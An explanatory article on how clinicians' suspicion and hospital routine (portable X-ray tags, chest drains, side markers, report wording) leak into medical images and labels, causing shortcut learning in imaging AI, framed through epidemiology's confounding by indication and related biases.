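# Confounding by clinical workflow in medical imaging AI, and its lessons for oversight

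## How a clinician's suspicion enters a medical image and its label

Medical imaging AI takes an image made during a patient's care, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of a mole, and estimates the probability that the patient has a given disease. Developers build most of it by machine learning. They gather thousands of images from hospital archives, attach a label to each, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and run a program that adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels.

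Clinicians originally ordered the images now used to train software because they were worried about a patient, and the images contain signs of that concern as well as of the disease. A program can score well by detecting either. Epidemiologists call a closely related problem confounding by indication, where the reason for giving a treatment or test is itself linked to the outcome.

Much of the evidence concerns chest X-rays because the big public archives hold them. CheXpert has 224,316 images from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 from one Boston hospital, and ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Much current research still relies on these collections, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025).

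### The request

A seventy-year-old patient on a hospital ward develops a fever and a cough. A doctor suspects pneumonia and orders a chest X-ray. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) describes the next steps in Australian hospitals. The doctor fills in a request giving the reason for the examination. The request goes to a radiographer, who takes the picture, and then travels with the picture to a radiologist, the doctor who interprets it. Hospitals may also record how urgent the order is.

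A clinician's suspicion first enters the data through the decision to order an image. If nobody had worried about a patient's lungs, the archive would hold no X-ray from that day. The best measurement of how much an order alone can reveal comes from laboratory tests. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see what predicted three-year survival. For 233 of 272 common tests, the presence of an order was associated with survival, even after adjusting for age, sex and race. In 174 tests, either the result or the timing improved the prediction, and in 118 of those, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

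In one study of white blood cell counts, patients with a normal count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, while those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm had a rate of 91.4%. The blood draw itself does little harm, but doctors rarely order one at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill.

Those records date from 2005 and 2006, and survival is a cruder outcome than a diagnosis, but the mechanism still operates. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a deployed hospital model whose risk scores depended partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests. The scores fell when the data became outdated, which a clinician could easily mistake for an improvement in the patient's condition. The developers had anticipated this effect but did not detect it before deployment.

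### The picture

When a patient is too weak to walk to the X-ray department, the radiographer wheels a machine to the bed. In the standard view, the beam passes from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA). At the bedside, it usually passes from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP), often from 40 inches away instead of 72. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* explains that the bedside arrangement magnifies the heart. Some very sick patients therefore seem to have enlarged hearts because of the beam's direction and distance.

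Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, compared 44,805 AP images with 67,299 PA images from ChestX-ray14. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air) were 3.27 times as high on the AP images, and the odds of a label for an enlarged heart were 1.19 times as high. Yayan attributes the differences to both optics and sicker patients, but the archive has no measure of severity that would separate the two.

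The radiographer also marks the image with an L or an R to show the side of the body, either by placing a radiopaque letter (one that blocks X-rays) in the beam or by adding a digital letter afterwards. Chung, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, checked 421 images at an Australian children's hospital. Radiographers had used the radiopaque letter correctly on 23.5% of the images taken in the department and on none of the 56 taken with a portable machine. In that sample, a correct radiopaque letter therefore showed that the child had come to the department. Marking habits differ between hospitals, so the same letter may be uninformative elsewhere.

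A *finding* is a feature of the image that the disease causes. One example, from the physician John Zech's essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, is a dark line between two pieces of bone, which indicates a fracture. A *workflow marker* is a feature that the routine of care causes, such as a PORTABLE tag, a ruler beside a mole or a tube in the chest. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of shortcuts in medical image questions, lists catheters, drains, monitoring leads, bedside equipment and view markers among the cues that can reveal an answer. A workflow marker can look just like a finding, as the magnified heart on a bedside film does.

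Software can detect some traces of a clinician's suspicion that a person cannot see in the image. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict 20 facts about each image. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the clinician had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. Priority reflects how urgent the clinician thought the case was, and the models predicted it from the image about as well as they predicted the fracture. Part of that accuracy may come from the injury, since an obviously hurt patient gets an urgent order.

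### The report and the label

The radiologist reads the image with the clinician's request at hand, which is good medicine. Most of the 20 studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed found that clinical information improved the reading, but it also changes what radiologists see. In a 1981 experiment by Doubilet and Herman, a suggestive history raised the detection of subtle abnormalities on chest X-rays from 38% to 84%, and all nine false alarms were findings that the history had suggested. In a 1993 experiment, Babcook and colleagues attached histories to ambiguous X-rays of children. A history of bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, led radiologists to report more signs of it on the films of healthy children but made no significant difference on the films of sick ones. These are small studies of moderate quality, and two of the 16 that measured accuracy found no effect, so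 the size of the change is uncertain.

The reason for the order also affects what the radiologist leaves out of the report. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest X-ray studies from the images alone and another group label them from the reports alone. The image group marked an enlarged heart in 121 studies and the report group in 37. The image group marked consolidation in 143 studies and the report group in 257. Two experts reviewed selected disagreements and found that the reporting radiologist had mostly written down findings relevant to the reason for the order and left out the rest.

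*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison between report readers and image readers on 500 CheXpert studies. Their agreement averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement is an artefact of the labelling rules, under which report readers were instructed to leave general categories blank whenever a more specific one applied. Clinical knowledge in the reports also contributed. In 49 studies the report readers marked fluid in the lungs and the image readers did not, partly because the reports contained phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema", which a radiologist writes after seeing an earlier film.

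Finally, software turns the report into a label. The CheXpert labeller, a set of hand-written rules, marks each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report on a lymphoma patient with a fever, "here to evaluate for pneumonia". The radiologist found "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the labeller marked the image positive for pneumonia because it misclassified the denial as an assertion. The radiologist was answering the doctor's question, so the doctor's suspicion became the label even though the radiologist had rejected it.

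Mistakes of that kind are becoming rarer. Language models now do much of the extraction, and *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports accuracies of 98.1% to 99.0% on X-rays of the arm and hand. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to recheck the labels of a public chest CT archive. The new labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, and in a sample of 97 disagreements a radiologist sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. But these figures measure how accurately the labels reflect the reports. Even error-free extraction would carry any influence of the clinician's request on the radiologist's report into the labels. *Med-AR* (2026), which used Gemini 3 Flash to extract labels from reports, accordingly describes them as weak supervision and not as validated truth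 about the images.

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, tested how well the written reason for ordering an examination predicts the label without the image. They used 15,000 chest examinations with five report-derived labels. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, a model that saw one image scored 0.643, a model that saw two scored 0.694, and a model that saw only the written reason scored 0.749. The reasons seldom named the condition outright. The image models were weak because they relied on a network trained on everyday photographs and not adapted to X-rays, so a better image model might well outscore the text model. Doctors also often suspect the right condition. Still, a fair part of what the label records was already written down before the image was taken.

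### Training, testing and scores

The patient's X-ray and its label are now a training example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a procedure typical of the field. They started with a convolutional neural network, a many-layered calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, already trained to sort ordinary photographs. For each X-ray, the network produced a number between 0 and 1, a formula called the loss measured how far that number was from the label, and an algorithm slightly changed the adjustable numbers to reduce the loss. They repeated this until the network stopped improving.

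To test whether the network had learned anything general, the researchers first split the patients into three groups, with 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings, and 20% held out for testing. No patient appeared in more than one group, so a network that had only memorised its training images would do badly on the test images.

Held-out testing can catch memorising, but not reliance on a pattern that the training and test groups share. Both groups passed through the same wards, machines and radiologists, and the same software labelled their images. If bedside X-rays are associated with pneumonia in the training group, they will be in the test group too, and a network that exploits the link will score higher. Training doesn't correct for this, because the loss depends only on the output and the label, not on which part of the image produced the output. In an example from Zech's essay,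 the network correctly ranked a patient with signs of pneumonia as higher risk than 97.5% of the others. But a heatmap, which roughly shows which regions pushed the output up or down, placed the strongest contributions at the lower edges of the image and showed that two of the most suspicious patches of lung had counted against pneumonia.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developers meant the model to detect. A workflow marker becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour as other names, the last after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

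The usual scores are easiest to see on real counts. Badgeley and colleagues tested their fracture model on 5,970 held-out hip X-rays:

| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 153 | 1,480 |
| Model does not flag it | 54 | 4,283 |

*Prevalence* is the share of cases with the disease, here 207 of 5,970, or 3.5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, 153 of 207, or 74%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, 4,283 of 5,763, also 74%. Yet only 9% of the flagged images show a fracture, because healthy hips are much more common. When the researchers tested the same model on a set cut down to one normal image per fracture, sensitivity and specificity barely changed, but 76% of the flagged images showed a fracture.

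The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it does not depend on the score at which the model flags a case. The results above use this measure, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The hip model's AUC was 0.78.

*Calibration* measures whether scores match how often disease occurs. Among images scored 3%, about 3 in 100 should come from patients with the disease. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged but makes a calibrated model miscalibrated. When Zech and colleagues moved pneumonia models between hospitals, the calibration slope, ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. All these measures compare outputs with labels, so a model can do well on every one of them whether it relies on the bone's appearance or on clues from the paperwork.

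### The disease or the supervisor

The archive used for supervised learning comes from the ordinary work of doctors, radiographers and radiologists, whose judgments affect both the images and the labels. A model that predicts the labels well may therefore have learned those judgments rather than the disease. This matters to a doctor who suspects pneumonia and orders an X-ray to get independent evidence. If the model's percentage reflects her own suspicion, she may count that suspicion twice. Such a model is also least useful for patients whom nobody suspected of having the disease, although they would benefit most from a second opinion.

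The answer can also be a mix of both, in proportions that vary with the disease and the archive. Showing that a network could use a marker does not prove that it does. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) treats a feature's presence inside a model as necessary for a shortcut but not proof of one. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained models, also distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it. It recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content the same, then checking whether the prediction changes.

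## Confounding by indication and what it says about training data

Beta-blockers and diuretics both lower blood pressure. Among patients of a health cooperative in Washington State, those who took only a beta-blocker were 1.26 times as likely to have a first heart attack as those who took only a diuretic. Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies*, use these figures to show how a drug can seem to cause harm that comes from the illness it treats. Doctors also prescribe beta-blockers for angina, chest pain caused by diseased heart arteries, and patients with angina have more heart attacks whichever pill they take. The relative risk was 1.00 among patients with no cardiovascular disease and 1.83 among those who had it. Beta-blockers could conceivably harm people with diseased hearts, but Psaty and colleagues think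 it more likely that doctors prescribed them to sicker patients.

Confounding by indication takes its name from the indication, the medical reason for a treatment. Greenland and Neutra were already using the term in 1980, in *Control of confounding in the assessment of medical technology*. A *confounder* is a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, which distorts the apparent link between them. Angina is the confounder here. Psaty and colleagues add that a variable is not a confounder if it is merely a consequence of the supposed cause.

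Confounding by indication results from good medical practice. *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension* points out that sensible doctors first treat the patients who most need it. Treated and untreated patients therefore have different prospects before treatment begins.

Confounding can also explain only part of an association. When Psaty and colleagues compared calcium channel blockers with beta-blockers, which doctors use for the same conditions, the relative risk of a heart attack was 1.78. It fell to 1.59 after adjustment for cardiovascular disease and to 1.57 after adjustment for everything else on record. They calculated how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the rest. If 20% of patients had it, the confounder would have to multiply the odds of a heart attack by five and the odds of getting a calcium channel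 blocker by four.

Unrecorded confounders are a persistent concern because the indication is partly a clinician's opinion. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, notes that the bias depends on the prognosis a health professional expects for an individual patient. A pharmacy database records the prescription but seldom the concern about the patient that led to it.

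### The same problem in images

The same confounding occurs in medical imaging, with a workflow marker in place of the drug, the disease in place of the heart attack, and the clinician's suspicion in place of angina. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a bedside X-ray, or lays a ruler beside a mole before photographing it. Suspicion causes the marker and is correlated with the disease, since doctors' suspicions are right more often than chance. The marker therefore predicts the disease without causing it.

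A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Doctors strongly suspect a disease in 200 of 1,000 patients. Of these 200, 40% have the disease and 90% are imaged with a portable machine. Of the other 800, 5% have the disease and 10% are imaged with a portable machine. Within each group, the choice of machine is unrelated to who has the disease.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Share diseased |
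|---|---|---|---|
| High suspicion, portable machine | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| High suspicion, standard machine | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Low suspicion, portable machine | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Low suspicion, standard machine | 36 | 684 | 5% |

Altogether, 76 of the 260 patients with portable images (29%) have the disease, compared with 44 of the 740 with standard images (6%). A program that detected the PORTABLE tag and ignored the lungs would reach an AUC of 0.71. However, the tag does not help predict disease once the patient's suspicion group is known. The model has only the image, and in this example the tag is the best available substitute for the doctor's opinion.

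Confounding is stronger in the example than in most real data. The odds of disease are 6.5 times as high for its portable images as for the others, about twice the ratio that Yayan found for consolidation in real chest X-rays. High suspicion is also a much stronger confounder than the hypothetical one in the heart study. Both affect 20% of patients, but suspicion multiplies the odds of disease by about 13 and the odds of a portable image by 81. In practice, the link between suspicion and portable imaging may still be strong for patients too weak to leave their beds.

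Imaging researchers often use "confounder" to mean the marker itself. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* gives scanner models and acquisition protocols as examples. To an epidemiologist, the confounder in the table is the clinician's suspicion, and the tag is a visible sign of it. Developers who paint over the tag therefore leave other signs of that suspicion in the image, such as the monitoring leads and the bedside projection.

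### Splitting the score in two

Call the findings in an image F and the workflow markers W. The odds of disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Bayes' rule then splits the evidence in an image into two terms:

log-odds of disease given F and W = log-odds of disease given W + log [ P(F | disease, W) / P(F | no disease, W) ]

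The term for W alone measures how common the disease is among patients with the same workflow markers. The other term compares how often these findings occur in diseased and in healthy patients with those markers. Developers usually want a model that compares findings well, but a model can score well on the workflow term alone, as the AUC of 0.71 shows.

Suppose that a white patch on the lung appears in 70% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, whichever machine took the image. The log-odds of disease are −0.88 for an image with the portable tag and −2.76 for one without it. A patch adds 1.95 to the log-odds, and a clear lung subtracts 1.10. A patient with a patch has a 74% chance of disease if the image is portable and 31% if it is standard. For a patient with a clear lung, the chances are 12% and 2%. A model that used only the patch would have an AUC of 0.80, and one that used both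 the patch and the tag would have an AUC of 0.87.

If every diseased patient had the marker and no healthy patient did, the workflow term would determine every case and a model could ignore the findings. Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel, in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers under what they call total, strong, light and balanced confounding. The effect was most prominent under total confounding and varied with the dataset under strong and light confounding. It did not depend on the network's architecture, but they tested convolutional networks in 2022, so this result may not apply to later designs.

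W also rightly appears in the comparison of findings. Bedside films magnify the heart, so a wide heart shadow on one is weaker evidence of heart disease than on a standard film. A competent reader takes the projection into account. A model with no access to workflow information would misjudge some hearts, so relying on W is not always a fault.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) formally defines a dataset as unbiased if the remaining features don't help predict the label once the disease's own features are known. The paper focuses mainly on attributes such as race and sex, but *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) applies the same analysis to scanner artefacts that differ between hospitals. The data from the 1,000 patients fail this condition, because the probability of the label given the same patch is 74% with the tag and 31% without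 it.

Jones and Glocker also prove that if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a method that removes information an ordinary model would have used must lose some performance. In the example, removing the tag lowers the AUC from 0.87 to 0.80. They argue that this explains why earlier benchmarks of such methods found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

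### Where the comparison with drugs is loose

Drug studies are used to estimate what would happen if doctors gave the drug to someone who would otherwise go without it, and confounding makes that estimate wrong. A classifier only estimates how likely the disease is, given the image. If portable images come from sicker patients, the tag marking them as portable improves the estimate, so in that narrow sense there is no bias to correct.

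Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, note that researchers who estimate effects from hospital records treat the pattern of who gets measured as a nuisance, while those who build prediction models can use it as information. Of the 36 methodological articles they reviewed, 24 included the pattern in the model, for instance as a count of tests, and Sisk and colleagues recommend that others consider doing so.

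They add the condition that the routine must stay the same where the model is used. Suppose another hospital has the same 1,000 patients but images all of them at the bedside. The tag-only program would give every patient a 29% chance of disease, although only 12% have it, and its AUC would drop to 0.5. The routine can also change within one hospital. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, used synthetic data to show that a model may perform worse once it is in use, because staff who learn that certain variables are predictive may change what they record.

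The term "confounding" properly applies again when someone makes a causal claim about the model, such as "the score is high because of what is in the lung". That claim implies that the score would change if the lung changed, but would stay the same if only the tag changed.

Epidemiologists' remedies also apply to imaging AI. Psaty and colleagues restricted one analysis to patients without the indication and, in another, compared drugs with the same indications. Imaging researchers can similarly test a model only on patients who had the same kind of X-ray, or only on patients whose doctors ordered it for the same reason, as the hip fracture researchers later tried to do by matching. They can also use negative controls, which look for an association where no real effect could produce one. But researchers can adjust for a confounder only if it was recorded, and hospitals rarely record how worried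 a doctor was.

### Related biases

Epidemiologists have not always used the term consistently. *Confounding by indication*, an article on the term's use, found authors applying it to several different problems and proposed a separate name, *confounding by severity*, for cases where the severity of the disease causes the confounding. The proposal has not fully caught on, and *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a recent primer, still gives disease severity as its example of an indication.

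The distinction between indication and severity is useful for images. Suppose a model predicts which pneumonia patients will die. All of them had an X-ray for the same reason, but the sickest had theirs at the bedside. Comparing only patients with suspected pneumonia would therefore control for indication but not for severity.

*Verification bias* distorts a test's measured accuracy when only some patients get the gold-standard test. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have breast cancer, a model flags 80 of them, and doctors biopsy only the women it flags. The 20 missed cancers are not counted, so the model's sensitivity looks like 100% instead of 80%. Its specificity looks worse than it is, because the healthy women it correctly passed over are not counted either. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe this pattern and add that using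 a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both measures.

Cancer registries can record missed cases that are diagnosed later. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, names verification bias as their main limitation. Seven of the studies linked women who screened negative to a registry, while the other six reported only the cancers that screening had found.

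When the same gap affects training data, it is called *selective labels*, because the archive has labels only for patients whom somebody chose to test. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) give an example from skin cancer in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious under a magnifier, so a collection of biopsied lesions does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Training data drawn from it includes few of the harmless moles that most people have.

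Selection can also create links between unrelated variables. Suppose doctors biopsy a mole if it looks irregular or if the patient has a family history of melanoma. Among the biopsied moles, the ordinary-looking ones will mostly belong to patients with a family history, even if looks and history are unrelated in the population. *A structural approach to selection bias*, by Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, distinguishes confounding, which comes from a common cause of two variables, from selection bias, which comes from restricting the data by a common effect of them.

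Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, measured how badly selection can mislead developers about which input is useful. They built a simple logic task in which two inputs together determine the answer, then hid the second input and the answer in about half of 10,000 cases, with a probability that depended on the first input. The two inputs had nearly equal AUCs on the full data, 0.83 and 0.84, but their AUCs on the visible cases were 0.66 and 0.93.

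Weighting each visible case by the inverse of its chance of being visible brought the figures back to 0.83 and 0.85. This correction works only if recorded variables explain who got tested and everyone had some chance of a test. The first condition fails when doctors order tests on unrecorded hunches, and the second fails when a rule says never to biopsy normal-looking moles.

In the strict sense, *incorporation bias* occurs when the test under study forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of X-rays and CT for detecting blocked brain shunts, where the reference was the surgeons' decision to operate, and the surgeons had seen the scans. For a model trained on radiology reports, the overlap comes from the clinical context, which affects both the markers in the image and the words in the report. Castro and colleagues note that a radiologist's conclusion may rest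 on blood tests and other results as well as the image. The label then contains information that the imaging findings do not, and workflow markers may be the only way for a model to recover some of it.

Labels that come from the image alone have a different weakness because they leave out any disease the reader misses. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that detects inflammation at the root of a tooth, found that 33 of 44 studies used a human reading of the same image as the reference. In experiments on human jaws with tissue examination as the reference, readers of a single conventional X-ray film detected only 16% of the diseased roots, so a model could agree perfectly with such readers and still miss most of the disease.

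Finally, *informative presence* means that the existence of a measurement carries information about a patient's health, apart from its result. The laboratory tests that Agniel and colleagues studied are the standard example. In imaging, a patient with six chest X-rays in one week is probably very ill, whatever the films show. Developers now sometimes check whether their models use this information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses that test how much the pattern of measurement contributes to the predictions.

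### Three causal structures

Castro and colleagues recommend drawing a dataset's history as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to change, all else held constant, would alter the likelihood of B. If digitally editing the image could have changed the label, the image causes the label, as when a dermatologist calls a mole "suspicious" on sight. Editing the photograph would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes both the image and the label.

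*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists documented shortcuts in medical images, including skin markings, chest drains, side letters, scanner makers and the hospital of origin. Most have one of three structures when drawn as a diagram.

**Marks of suspicion** appear before the diagnosis. The main path runs disease → symptoms → suspicion → marker → image, while developers want the model to use the path disease → finding → image. For a mole, the finding itself may arouse suspicion, so the ruler partly reflects what the dermatologist saw. Age raises both the risk of disease and the doctor's suspicion, which adds a fork to the diagram. Only this fork is confounding in the strict sense. On the main path, suspicion is what Castro and colleagues call a mediator, a step between cause and effect. But both routes to the marker pass through suspicion,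 so comparing patients under equal suspicion blocks both, as it did among the 1,000 patients.

Clinical suspicion can also influence the label, through the request and the radiologist's report. The marker then predicts the label even among patients who do not have the disease. Jones and colleagues call the general pattern, in which different groups of patients are labelled by different criteria, an annotation disparity.

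**Traces of treatment** appear in images taken after the diagnosis. The path is disease → diagnosis → treatment → marker → image, and the best-known example is a chest drain. The drug researchers' definition of a confounder does not fit the drain, because the drain is a consequence of the disease and no common cause is necessary. Comparing patients whom doctors suspected equally before the diagnosis does not close this path, because the doctors have since found out who has the disease. Researchers have to compare patients at the same stage of treatment, or use only images from before treatment began.

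Differences between hospitals come closest to textbook confounding. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from the hospital to the scanner, which leaves traces in the image, and another runs from the hospital to the share of its patients who have the disease. Castro and colleagues draw the hospital with no arrows into it. This is a simplification where doctors send their sickest patients to a specialist centre, because illness then helps determine which hospital they attend.

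Findings can also differ between hospitals. Jones and colleagues describe ultrasound clinics whose referral policies differ, so their patients arrive at different stages of the same disease. The disease then looks different at each clinic, and the comparison of findings changes along with the workflow term. The range of patients also affects how accurate a test appears. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of MRI for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them.

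| Structure | Example of a marker | How it comes to predict disease | Comparison that closes the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of suspicion | Ruler beside a mole | Doctors mark the cases that worry them | Patients under equal suspicion |
| Trace of treatment | Chest drain | Doctors treat the patients they have diagnosed | Patients at the same stage of treatment |
| Difference between sites | Traces of a scanner model | Hospitals differ in both equipment and patients | Patients at the same hospital |

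Some markers belong in more than one row. Within a hospital, a PORTABLE tag reflects a patient's condition, but hospitals also differ in how many patients they image at the bedside.

The data alone may not show which causal structure produced them, and Jones and colleagues stress that structures that produce identical data can still need different remedies. In the example of 1,000 patients, a researcher with only the tags and the diagnoses would see 76 diseased patients among 260 portable images and 44 among 740 standard ones. Two hospitals could produce the same counts if one used only portable machines and had sicker patients. Comparing patients within each hospital would then remove the link between tag and diagnosis, but it would do nothing if all 1,000 came from a single hospital and the cause was suspicion. Castro and colleagues therefore recommend first finding out how staff collected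 and labelled the images.

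## Three views of models that learn from clinical routine

Researchers broadly agree on how workflow markers get into medical images, but not on how much it matters when a model relies on them. Developers of some commercial systems blame this reliance on flaws in particular datasets and expect better data to fix it. Several researchers who documented the best-known cases think that any archive of routine care will encourage this reliance. Others point out that a clinician's suspicion is good evidence of disease, and see no reason to keep a model from using it.

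### A defect of the dataset

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. If an archive labels pneumothorax but not drains, a model that detects the tube scores almost as well as one that detects the collapse, and the tube is easier to see. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, attribute this shortcut to the combination of a strong correlation between drains and pneumothorax and a missing drain label. They favour comprehensive labelling, as in Annalise CXR, a commercial program trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. A drain label shows developers how few untreated patients they have, so that they can collect more, though the label itself does not remove the correlation.

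Developers can also show a model where the disease is. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a program that learned partly from outlines of the detached lung lining on the training images. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that cropping an X-ray to zoom in on the hip joint may exclude clues at the edges and preserve detail that shows a fracture. Some dermatologists advise their colleagues to keep rulers and ink out of photographs.

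These remedies rest on the idea that a model relies on clinical routine when the disease is too hard to learn. Zech and colleagues note that developers often shrink X-rays to about 224 pixels on a side, which destroys small findings and can lead a model to use confounders instead. Badgeley and colleagues suspect that their model relied on hospital routine partly because only 572 of its 17,587 training images showed a fracture.

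The example of 1,000 hypothetical patients shows why better data could work. Using the portable tag as well as the white patch raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.87. Suppose the model learned to recognise subtler signs from a larger and cleaner archive, and found one in 99% of diseased patients and 1% of healthy ones. Its AUC would then be 0.990 without the tag and 0.994 with it, so learning the tag would improve its performance in training very little.

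That argument holds only if the disease is visible. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a pneumothorax may not show on an X-ray of a patient lying down. They also suggest that a model may rely more on associated features when the finding itself is hard to identify.

### A consequence of using hospital records

The date beside a diabetes code in a hospital database is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. Agniel and colleagues use this example to argue that such databases record patients' interactions with the health system as well as their health. They add that methods for cleaning noisy data mostly assume random errors, whereas doctors and patients act with a purpose. A larger archive averages out random errors, but if hospitals habitually image the sickest patients in bed with portable machines, more images only make the link between those machines and disease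 more certain.

The problem is harder to correct in images than in laboratory records. As Badgeley and colleagues point out, a database stores the time of a blood test separately from its result, so a researcher can analyse either alone. An X-ray contains traces of both the disease and the clinical routine in the same pixels.

Finer labels help only with problems that somebody anticipated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a broad label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case, so a good average score can hide poor performance on one of them. The paper recommends labelling the subgroups in test data, but warns that a labelling scheme is limited by its author's understanding, that labelling every subgroup may be impossible, and that a new treatment can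 leave traces that make the scheme obsolete.

Current research raises the same concern. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checking a model's results by recorded category misses failures that come from unrecorded features of the image signal. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the information developers have about their images does not always match the subgroups on which models fail.

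Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on clinical routine if both hospitals follow the same routine. Zech observes in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* that clinicians order portable X-rays for much the same reasons everywhere, so a model that associates portable images with pneumonia would probably keep much of its accuracy at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues conclude that such a model may generalise well and still have little clinical use. Their example is a model that has learned to detect chest drains and so misses patients who arrive at an emergency department with an untreated pneumothorax.

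They also don't think developers can avoid the problem by building a model for one hospital, since its wards may use different scanners for patients with different rates of disease. They still recommend testing at many hospitals, because that can reveal the habits that differ between hospitals.

### Suspicion as evidence

Radiologists generally read images better when they have the clinician's request, and Castillo and colleagues want standards for the information that referring doctors supply. If this context helps a trained reader, a model without it is at a disadvantage.

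Agniel and colleagues make the best argument for this view, although they also argue that the routine of care shapes every record. A test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which nobody records in a form a computer can use. They object to treating such traces as noise because that discards information about the patient.

A model that depends on local habits may fail elsewhere, but some researchers accept that. Futoma, Simons and colleagues argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020) that demanding broad generalisability can mean overlooking systems that would be useful at the bedside. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) proposes testing a model repeatedly at the hospital that uses it. Repeated tests could also catch a change in the routine the model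 depends on.

The comparison with radiologists is imperfect, however. Castillo and colleagues' review includes a 1994 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues in which nine readers interpreted 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score was 0.675 with no history, 0.745 when they received an appropriate history before looking at the film, and 0.693 when they received it afterwards, which was not significantly better than with no history. The history apparently helped by guiding the search. A model that merely raises its estimate for every portable image is not using that information to guide a search.

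Badgeley and colleagues accept the argument from evidence when a model acts alone, as developers have proposed for retinopathy screening (checking for damage to the retina). They say such a model can benefit from information about the patient and the hospital's routine, whether or not anyone knows it is using that information. They reject the argument when the model is a decision aid, whose score a radiologist combines with the patient's history, symptoms and examination. The radiologist cannot tell how much of the score is new evidence and how much repeats what she already knows.

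Suppose a doctor strongly suspects disease in one of the hypothetical patients and starts from a probability of 40%. The patient has a portable X-ray, and the lung is clear. A model that uses both the tag and the lung gives a probability of 12%, because the tag raises its estimate and the clear lung lowers it again. But 12% is also the average for all 1,000 patients. If the doctor treats the score as an independent reading of the lung, she will conclude that the X-ray added no information and stay at 40%, although the clear lung should have lowered her estimate to 18%.

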